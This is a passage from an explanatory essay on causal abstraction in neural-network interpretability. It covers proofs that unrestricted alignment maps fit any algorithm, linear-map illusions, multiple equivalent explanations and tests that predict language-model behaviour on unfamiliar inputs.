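The theorem states that the algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of the network. "Distributed" means the match holds through a map of this kind. "Input-restricted" means an intervention may set coordinates only to values that the network produces on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Unlike a domain restriction, this does not limit the inputs that the claim covers.

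The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some activations make the network prefer that output to all others.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
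5. The network gives the right output on every input. The algorithm does so by definition, so the two always agree.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though not universal. For example, ReLU can erase the difference between two inputs, and some language models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfies the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding.

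### How the map supplies the answer

The proof builds the map layer by layer. It first converts all the activations that occur in practice into coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the entire set of activations it came from. After an intervention, the coordinate from the source therefore reveals everything about the source, and the remaining coordinates reveal everything about the base. Because this mixed list never occurs in an ordinary run, the proof can convert it back to unused activations that make the network output what the algorithm predicts.

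In the three-unit adding network, for example, the units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and only the second affects the output. Their activations are (3, 6, 3) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 15, 6) on the source input (4, 5, 6). We can label each set of activations with ten times the first unit plus the third, which gives 33 for the base and 96 for the source. The map can then convert the base activations into (33, 33, 33) and the source activations into (96, 96, 96).

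Taking the first coordinate from the source produces (96, 33, 33). An algorithm that first adds x and y predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12, so we let the map convert (96, 33, 33) back into the activations 0.5, 12 and 0.5. No ordinary input produces these activations, and the network outputs 12. The network has 190 different sets of activations, so there are 35,910 such mixed lists, and we can treat them all the same way, using different fractions to keep the map one-to-one. Interchange accuracy for x + y is now 100 percent at the first coordinate, compared with 6.7 percent at the first unit. To claim instead that this coordinate stores z, we convert the same list into 0.5, 9 and 0.5, because the prediction is then 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

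This network also shows why the proof needs the second assumption. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations in the middle layer, so no map can make that layer fit an algorithm that stores x alone.

To build the map, we had to work out x + y for the source, add z from the base and find activations that produce the result. The map therefore does the addition that the network is claimed to do. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

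### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on examples and scored them on interventions held back from training. For the non-linear maps, they used reversible neural networks, whose steps can be undone exactly.

The first experiment used the pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithms that store one or both equalities matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found in 2023. With non-linear maps, they matched it almost perfectly in every layer. Even an untrained network reached a match of over 80 percent in the first layer with the most complex map.

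The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50 percent with every kind of map, although by the theorem a perfect map exists. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the information. But some inputs were nearly indistinguishable: in the third layer, the smallest distance between inputs with the same two equality values was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 between inputs whose values differed. A map trained on 1,000 interventions scored over 99 percent on them, while a map trained on 1.28 million scored no more than 55 percent even on its own training examples. The researchers concluded that their maps probably lacked the capacity for this algorithm. The low score still reflects a real property of the network, which gives similar activations to inputs it treats alike.

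In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm the network followed because they had trained it on interventions. The task was to decide whether "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true, where a, b and c each say whether two objects are equal. One algorithm stores "a and b" and "b and c", while the other stores b and "a or c". Both always give the same final answer. A location with no effect would score 50 percent. The table shows the approximate scores in the layer the researchers had trained.

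| Network trained to store | Its own algorithm, linear map | The other algorithm, linear map | Either algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| b, "a or c" | 100% | 65% | 100% |

This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the theorem alone, because the non-linear maps were easy enough to learn and hid a difference that linear maps had detected.

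The researchers also tested four Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which end just before the recipient's name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the algorithm matched untrained versions of all four models with 100 percent interchange accuracy.

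A model that can't do the task can match an algorithm that does it because the map determines the activations that the later layers receive, and the researchers had trained the map on a million interventions to produce the right name. The intervention changes nothing, and leaves the model to answer by itself, only when the base and source have the same activations. Such pairs are rare in a large test set, so a model can violate the fifth assumption and still have a nearly perfect score. However, the match disappeared in the untrained model when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data.

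During training, the simplest map that worked became simpler. The largest model began to do the task at around step 3,000. Maps with four and eight layers scored almost perfectly from the start, except that the four-layer map dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers scored perfectly only later, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Five other training runs gave similar results, except that one model never learned the task and the researchers found no good map for another.

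### Choosing the inputs as well as the map

An algorithm for the wrong task normally violates the fifth assumption. But a researcher who can also choose the inputs can make the assumption true by keeping only those on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Sutter and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their formal assumptions allow it. The fifth one is

$$T(x) = \arg\max_{y}\, p_N(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

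where X is the set of inputs, T(x) is the right output and p_N is the probability that the network gives to each output. The proof doesn't require X to contain every input that the network could receive. We can therefore let X be the inputs on which network and algorithm agree, and let T be whatever the algorithm computes. Part of a countable set is still countable, and inputs that produced different activations still do. The third and fourth assumptions concern the network's activations and size, so they hold as before. The theorem then applies to any algorithm that agrees with the network somewhere.

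Suppose a network adds three digits and has a layer that holds them separately. Someone might claim that it multiplies them by computing P = x × y and then P × z. The sum and the product are equal for (0, 0, 0) and for the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, so the claim is limited to these seven inputs. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (2, 3, 1) as the source, the algorithm takes P = 6 from the source and z = 3 from the base, and predicts 18. A free map can convert the mixed coordinates into the activations 6.5, 6 and 5.5, which the network adds to get 18. All 49 interventions succeed, including 30 that change the output, so the adding network passes as a multiplier on these inputs.

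If the map can be chosen freely, several of the earlier tests for a chosen subset become weaker. The largest perfect set contains every input on which the network and algorithm agree, so its size measures only ordinary accuracy. Any rival algorithm that gives the same outputs on those inputs fits just as well. Effective interventions do not help either, because the map can make them all succeed. The false claim about multiplication even holds on a set of inputs that is simple to describe, those whose sum equals their product. A researcher could still show that this claim is false by checking the other 993 inputs, where the network's answers are not products. That check would not distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answer on every input, such as one that adds x and y first and one that adds y and z first.

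Selecting a small set of inputs also gives linear maps more freedom. A flat boundary can divide points in general position into any two groups if there are no more points than dimensions. A layer of BERT has 768 activations for each word, so some direction would separate the 98 examples in the 2020 set according to almost any yes-or-no variable. This guarantees only that the variable can be read out. Interventions succeed only if the direction also affects the output in the right way, so a linear map does not fit every algorithm even on a small set.

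### Accepting every map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion that a network implements every algorithm it fits under some map. Like Woodward, they hold that we explain something by finding what we could change to control it. A perfect map offers complete control in this sense, because it specifies how to produce every effect the algorithm predicts and how to change one variable while leaving the others alone.

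They test this position on a circuit for the pairs task. Its variable D1 records whether the first two objects are equal, but nothing depends on D1. The variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the circuit outputs it. A one-to-one map still turns this circuit into the usual algorithm, which compares the equalities B1 and B2. The map sets B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 when D1 and D2 are the same and to 0 when they differ. To intervene on B1, the experimenter has to fix D1 and replace the rule for D2 with one that uses only the last two objects.

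Many people would say that this circuit does not really compare two equalities. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute that reaction to our sense of what makes a good explanation. They count the circuit as an implementation in a minimal sense, but they think an explanation should do more, above all help predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

This position is consistent, but it makes the word "implements" much less informative. If every map counts, a reader who learns that a network implements an algorithm learns little more than that the network gives the right outputs, has enough neurons and keeps its inputs distinct. Anything else the reader might want to know is in the map. The experimenter does have real control over the network, since setting the adding network's activations to 6.5, 6 and 5.5 makes it output 18. However, the experimenter has to do the multiplication first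 to know which activations to use.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly difficult to learn. This was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not for the algorithms that store equalities or for the one tested on Pythia.

### Linear maps and the cost of complexity

Most interpretability researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. One reason is that each layer starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. A linear map also can't contain a table that assigns a separate result to each combination of base and source input.

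Restricting the mapping to linear ones will hide any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example in 2024, in small networks they had trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose length encoded, by its order of magnitude, the symbol's position in the sequence. A symbol that appeared twice therefore lay on the same line both times. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models do store some concepts non-linearly, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Part of this disagreement is over the word "linear", which some researchers also apply to a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

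Researchers cannot easily settle the question with causal abstraction, because they must assume an answer before choosing a map. Sutter and colleagues found it natural to favour linear storage in Pythia, where the linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy, but they could not justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

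Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. The difference in complexity is obvious in extreme cases. The rotation by 20 degrees that revealed the two inputs of the AND network takes one number to describe, while the map for the adding network needed 35,910 entries, about as many as the results it was supposed to explain. Most cases lie in between, and nobody has established how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map. Researchers who used probes faced the same question. They tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the probe's description length, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled the question.

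Even without an agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, a researcher can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, much as Wu and colleagues used random directions for Alpaca. In Pythia, the eight-layer map scores perfectly both before and after training, so its score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map scores nearly perfectly only after training, so its result is worth reporting.

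### A linear map that activates an idle unit

A linear map can also produce a perfect score at a location that plays no part in the network's ordinary computation. For example, suppose a network with three units outputs a variable v, which is 0 or 1. The first unit holds v but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. The third also holds v and has an output weight of 1, so it alone produces the network's ordinary output.

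A researcher who looks only at the first two units might try the diagonal direction between them. If v is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, the intervention raises both units by 0.5. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as an algorithm that stores v predicts. In the opposite case, both units fall by 0.5, and the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, again as predicted. Interchange accuracy is 100 percent, although the first unit never affects anything and the second never varies in an ordinary run. This happens because the intervention uses the difference in the first unit to change the second, which changes the output.

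Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called results of this kind an "interpretability illusion", because the intervention may change the output through a normally dormant parallel pathway. According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a direction and depend on the definition of causality. Wu and colleagues also argued, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still succeeds if it lets people predict and manipulate the model. That paper treats the dispute as resolved once everyone states what they want the explanation for.

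The three-unit network supports this to some extent. The diagonal direction is enough for someone who only wants to control the network's output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally arrives at its answer. Holding the second unit at 0 would reveal the mistake, because it leaves every ordinary answer unchanged but makes every previously effective intervention fail. A claim that the network implements an algorithm is usually meant to describe its normal computation, so Makelov and colleagues' warning applies to it.

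### Many perfect explanations of one network

More than one algorithm can fit the same network, even when researchers allow only simple maps from groups of neurons to true and false. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two middle layers of three units, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers listed 56 logical formulas for this function and tested two. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is. Both formulas matched the network with 100 percent interchange accuracy, under a total of 159 different mappings.

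The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, then interpreted the units in those parts as logical operations. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

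Two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs of base and source, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so there are few ways to tell algorithms apart by intervening on these networks. A task with more varied inputs might rule out many of the alternatives. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they counted these without using interchange interventions to test any algorithm.

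They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may accept several explanations. But the two formulas for "exclusive or" assign different intermediate values to the same input, so a researcher who says the network computes one of them needs evidence against the other. Preferring the simpler formula helps little when the two differ by a single step.

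### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without proposing an algorithm for either. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. The pair scores near 1 if a network resembles the other network's variants as closely as it resembles its own.

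They first tried the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and the other two count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against Pythia models, compared with averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

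This method compares networks with each other instead of fitting a map from a network to a proposed algorithm, so no such map can be used to supply the algorithm's answers. But the comparison allows only linear transformations between networks, so it still depends on an assumption about how networks store information. For trained language models, researchers also need to know which parts matter for the task before they can change the others. A high score means that two models probably work alike, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they share.

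## Predicting behaviour on inputs outside the tested set

A researcher who has fitted an alignment map to one set of inputs can test it on others. If the network and the algorithm still match under the map, the map captures more than the cases used to build it. For this reason, successful prediction is the most common proposal for giving content to a limited claim. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls prediction the strongest form of evaluation because researchers must commit to a result before seeing it. How much a correct prediction proves depends on which new inputs they choose.

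### Two inputs that are always equal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, which can each be 0 or 1. Three other variables follow from them:

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

X5 is the output, so X1 determines the output and X2 has no effect on it. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the model only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

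In the proposed algorithm, Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The alignment map correctly pairs Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but it pairs Y1 with X2, the input that has no effect.

The algorithm still passes the test for causal abstraction, which in the post covers interventions on the intermediate variable Y2. On the input (0, 0), setting X3 to 1 gives the model's five variables the values 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The map translates these as (0, 1, 1), which the algorithm also produces when its input is 0 and Y2 is set to 1. The model and the algorithm match in all six cases, which consist of leaving Y2 alone, setting it to 0 or setting it to 1 on each of the two inputs.

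The algorithm predicts the model's output incorrectly only when the inputs differ. On (1, 0), the model outputs 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 because the map passes on only the value of X2. The algorithm's prediction is also wrong on (0, 1).

Testing more inputs of the same kind would not have helped. If X1 and X2 could be any number up to a million, a researcher could fit the map on a hundred equal pairs and test it on all the other equal pairs. Every prediction would be correct, even though a single unequal pair would refute the map.

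### Whether stating the condition is enough

One reader of the post replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, and gave a general construction. It numbers the n inputs on which an algorithm fits a model and includes each number as part of its input. A second model ignores the number up to n but adds 1 to every result when the number is higher. The algorithm fits this second model on all n inputs but not on the next one. This is quaddition again, with the threshold just beyond the tested cases. The post's author agreed, and said that researchers should think more about which assumptions would exclude such models.

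Another reader defended explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that nearly always work on the inputs they normally receive, although exceptions are easy to construct. The reader argued that an explanation of the typical case is still useful if it comes with its conditions. In the puzzle, the algorithm should explicitly include the condition "x1 = x2". The author answered that this condition is enough for correct predictions but does not make the algorithm a good explanation of how the model works on those inputs.

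The author is right about this algorithm. An arrow from X2 to the output means that changing X2 alone would change the output. This is false even when the two inputs are equal, and the test missed it because it never changed one input without the other. The condition would be enough for the weaker claim that the output equals the value the two inputs share, which predicts the same outputs but leaves open which input produces them.

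In a network, a researcher could also find the mistake without an unequal input, by checking that X2 has no connection to X3. So the puzzle shows that a claim can be correct about every output in its range and still be wrong about the cause, but it does not show that claims about a narrow range of inputs are always defective.

### Why explanations are expected to generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard want an explanation of a cognitive ability to describe compactly what the system is competent to do, including how it would handle new cases. They think it sensible to follow philosophers such as Nicholas Shea, who accept that a system represents something only if the representation is central to how the system generalises.

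In the example of the child who compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, the algorithm does not change when arrows replace the faces. The child only has to map "up" and "down" to values of B2, the variable for the second pair. How a system implements the algorithm therefore matters. If the variable corresponds to something foreign to the way the system works, there is little reason to expect it to take the right value for new objects.

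They would also use this to distinguish their two circuits for the pairs task, only one of which compares two equalities. Four binary inputs give only 16 cases, and the circuits give the same output in every one, so we can't tell them apart by predicting their outputs.

Two systems that agree on the tested inputs might differ in what they could learn next. Suppose each knows ten shapes and is then given inputs made of a pair of those shapes followed by a pair drawn from two new arrows. There are 100 ordered pairs of shapes and four of arrows, which makes 400 combinations. A system with a separate variable for the second pair only has to learn the variable's value for each of the four arrow pairs, while one that maps all four objects directly to an answer has to get all 400 combinations right. After training on a few combinations, we would expect the first system to handle the rest, but would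 have no such reason to expect it of the second.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether causal explanations help with unfamiliar inputs. The experiments, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, examined whether a variable located in a model using familiar inputs could predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly.

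The researchers chose five tasks: the price question that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca, the sentences about Mary and John, factual recall, multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. For each task they made two unfamiliar versions by changing something that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding typos. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. For instance, rephrasing the sentences about Mary and John lowered its accuracy from 98 to 71 percent.

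Their main method, counterfactual simulation, runs interchange interventions with the new input as the source. Suppose a new sentence introduces two people and the model answers with the second name. If it found the answer in the usual way, the location that normally records the position should now hold "second". The researchers copy the activity at this location into runs on familiar sentences that the model answers correctly, and check whether it now gives the second name in each of them. With k familiar inputs b₁ to b_k, the score for a new input x is

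$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{L \leftarrow x}(b_i) = A_{V \leftarrow v}(b_i)\,\right]$$

where v is the value that the model's own answer to x implies. A high score predicts that the answer is correct. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to compute it.

The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from internal activity. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives some of the results.

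| Inputs | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on the prompt's last token | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in dollars | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Prices in another format | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Two people, usual names | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| Two people, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Exam questions | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.770 |

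On familiar inputs, the simpler methods are sometimes better. The probe is the best of the three on dollar prices, but it loses most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changes. Counterfactual simulation loses little. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the sentences about two people, the probe's score fell to 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

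This is good evidence that the located variables are useful beyond the inputs on which researchers found them. The model does not match the algorithm on many of the new inputs, and the method works because the model usually gets those inputs wrong. Researchers can therefore tell whether the algorithm applies to a new input without first checking the answer. Critics of hedged laws said nobody could do this for the condition "other things being equal".

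The advantage was smallest on the exam questions, where researchers knew least about the mechanism. These questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the algorithm describes little more than their multiple-choice format. The method also assumes that the model stores variables along linear directions.

Locations with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted correctness better on unfamiliar inputs, but some locations in early layers had high interchange accuracy and still predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables at these locations whether or not it then answers correctly. They recommend choosing between locations with similar interchange accuracy by how well each predicts correctness.

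### New inputs of the same kind

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem about unrestricted maps does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

The map that made the adding network fit any algorithm needed an entry for each of 35,910 mixtures of base and source activity. A researcher who had seen only the digits 0 to 8 could fill in 23,256 of them and would have to guess the other 12,654. In the version of the network whose first unit does affect the output, swapping that unit works for the digit 9 without any new entry.

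Maps learned from examples do better than such a table. The non-linear ones often succeeded on held-out interventions, though one failed on new names. How far learned maps generalise is still an open question.

A linear map can also pass a test on held-out data without describing anything the network does. In their later work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The algorithm makes a verb singular if its subject is masculine and plural if feminine, so "the woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". No competent model of English works this way, but the researchers learned a map under which changing the subject's gender changed the verb's number, and it worked on sentences they had kept out of training.

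The map combined two directions that the model does not normally connect, much like the diagonal direction that activated an idle unit. One direction separates masculine from feminine subjects, and the other pushes the model towards a singular or a plural verb. The map used a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. The researchers also proved that rotations alone can produce the same effect under stricter conditions.

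A more plausible algorithm had the same problem. In the sum 27 + 64, the units add up to more than 9, so 1 carries to the tens. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that produced such changes in Llama-3.1-8B on new sums. But when they removed the two directions that the map used, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. Removing two random directions made no difference on average. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not need these directions to add.

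The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, although a real carry changes it only by 10. This resembles Woodward's objection that the completer account makes it a law that charged particles accelerate at any rate you like.

### Carrying an alignment over to different inputs

Several studies from 2026 set a stricter standard than success on further examples from the same source. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews the reasons for concern: paraphrasing the prompts that define a task can markedly change which circuit a search method finds, and explanations can look faithful on the inputs used to find them but fail on others.

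Scores vary even when nothing has changed, so a small drop on new inputs may not be a real failure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* takes a circuit found on one version of a task and compares its score on a second version with that of a circuit found directly on the second. To estimate ordinary variation, it repeatedly draws two random resamples from the same 200 test prompts and records the difference between their scores. Typically, 95 percent of these differences are within 5.6 percentage points. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the 95 percent limits for both versions. Without such a rule, a researcher could mistake a difference of three or four points for evidence that the mechanism does not extend to the second version.

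A match on a study's own test inputs often doesn't show which explanation is correct. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used a version of distributed alignment search to test three hypotheses about how language models choose pronouns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best locations for the three hypotheses scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.74, so the search found some support for each. The study also tested whether directions learned for one mechanism work for another, because if they did, the three matches would not be evidence for three separate mechanisms.

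*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses transfer to argue for a shared mechanism. "Mental spaces" are separate contexts within a text, such as what is true and what a character believes. The study learns directions for one type of space and tests them on others, because directions that merely overfit would not be expected to transfer. It also counts only the amount by which the learned directions' effect exceeds that of other interventions.

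Transfer of this kind is good evidence that a map has not memorised its examples, but weaker evidence against a parasite feature. The map from gender to verb number should work on any new sentence in which the same two directions exist, even one of a different form. Its success would show that both directions are stable, but not whether the model ever connects them.

The explanation that scores best on familiar inputs may not do best on new ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same search method found for the same task. In some pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse on held-out inputs. The average gap in one group of such pairs was 11.75 percentage points.

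### How far a claim has to reach

It is reasonable to require a claim about a mechanism to hold on untested inputs within the range its author states, but not on every possible input. The construction with numbered inputs can make any algorithm fail one step beyond its tested range, and invariance accounts of laws accept generalisations that hold only within limits.

Even this requirement is too strict for some true claims, because there may be no untested inputs left. For example, a researcher can test the adding network on all thousand of its inputs. A correct account of the network still predicts the results of other interventions. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, setting x + y to its value from (4, 5, 6) and z to its value from (7, 8, 9) should give 9 + 9 = 18. An experimenter who had changed only one variable at a time would not have tested this combination.

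A true account can also fail when applied to inputs that its mechanism does not handle. Suppose a model finds the right name in "Mary and John" sentences by a method that depends on the order of the clauses. If the clauses are reversed, the model stops using that method, so an accurate description of it no longer fits. This failure refutes the claim that the model always works this way, but not the claim that it does so on the original sentences. A description that includes the dependence on clause order predicts the failure.

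Some mechanisms are real but of little use for predicting what people want to know. The early-layer variables in Huang and colleagues' experiments may be an example. If the model computes them correctly before both right and wrong answers, even a perfect account of them will not show which answers are wrong, though it could still predict the effect of changing the variables. Using correctness as the only test would reject the account for not predicting something outside its scope.

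Predicting well is not enough either. On dollar prices, the probe predicted correctness better than counterfactual simulation did, even though its training had not required it to find activity that the model uses. It lost this advantage when the currency changed.

The value of a new input as a test therefore depends little on how different it looks. In the forum puzzle, (1, 0) differs from (1, 1) in one digit and settles the question. For the carry, the useful experiment removed the two directions on ordinary sums and needed no new ones. Both tests worked because the rival explanations predicted different results. A researcher might claim that a model compares prices with two bounds, but only for prices in dollars. They can test this in the same way with new dollar prices for which a model that used the midpoint of the range would give a different answer after the intervention.
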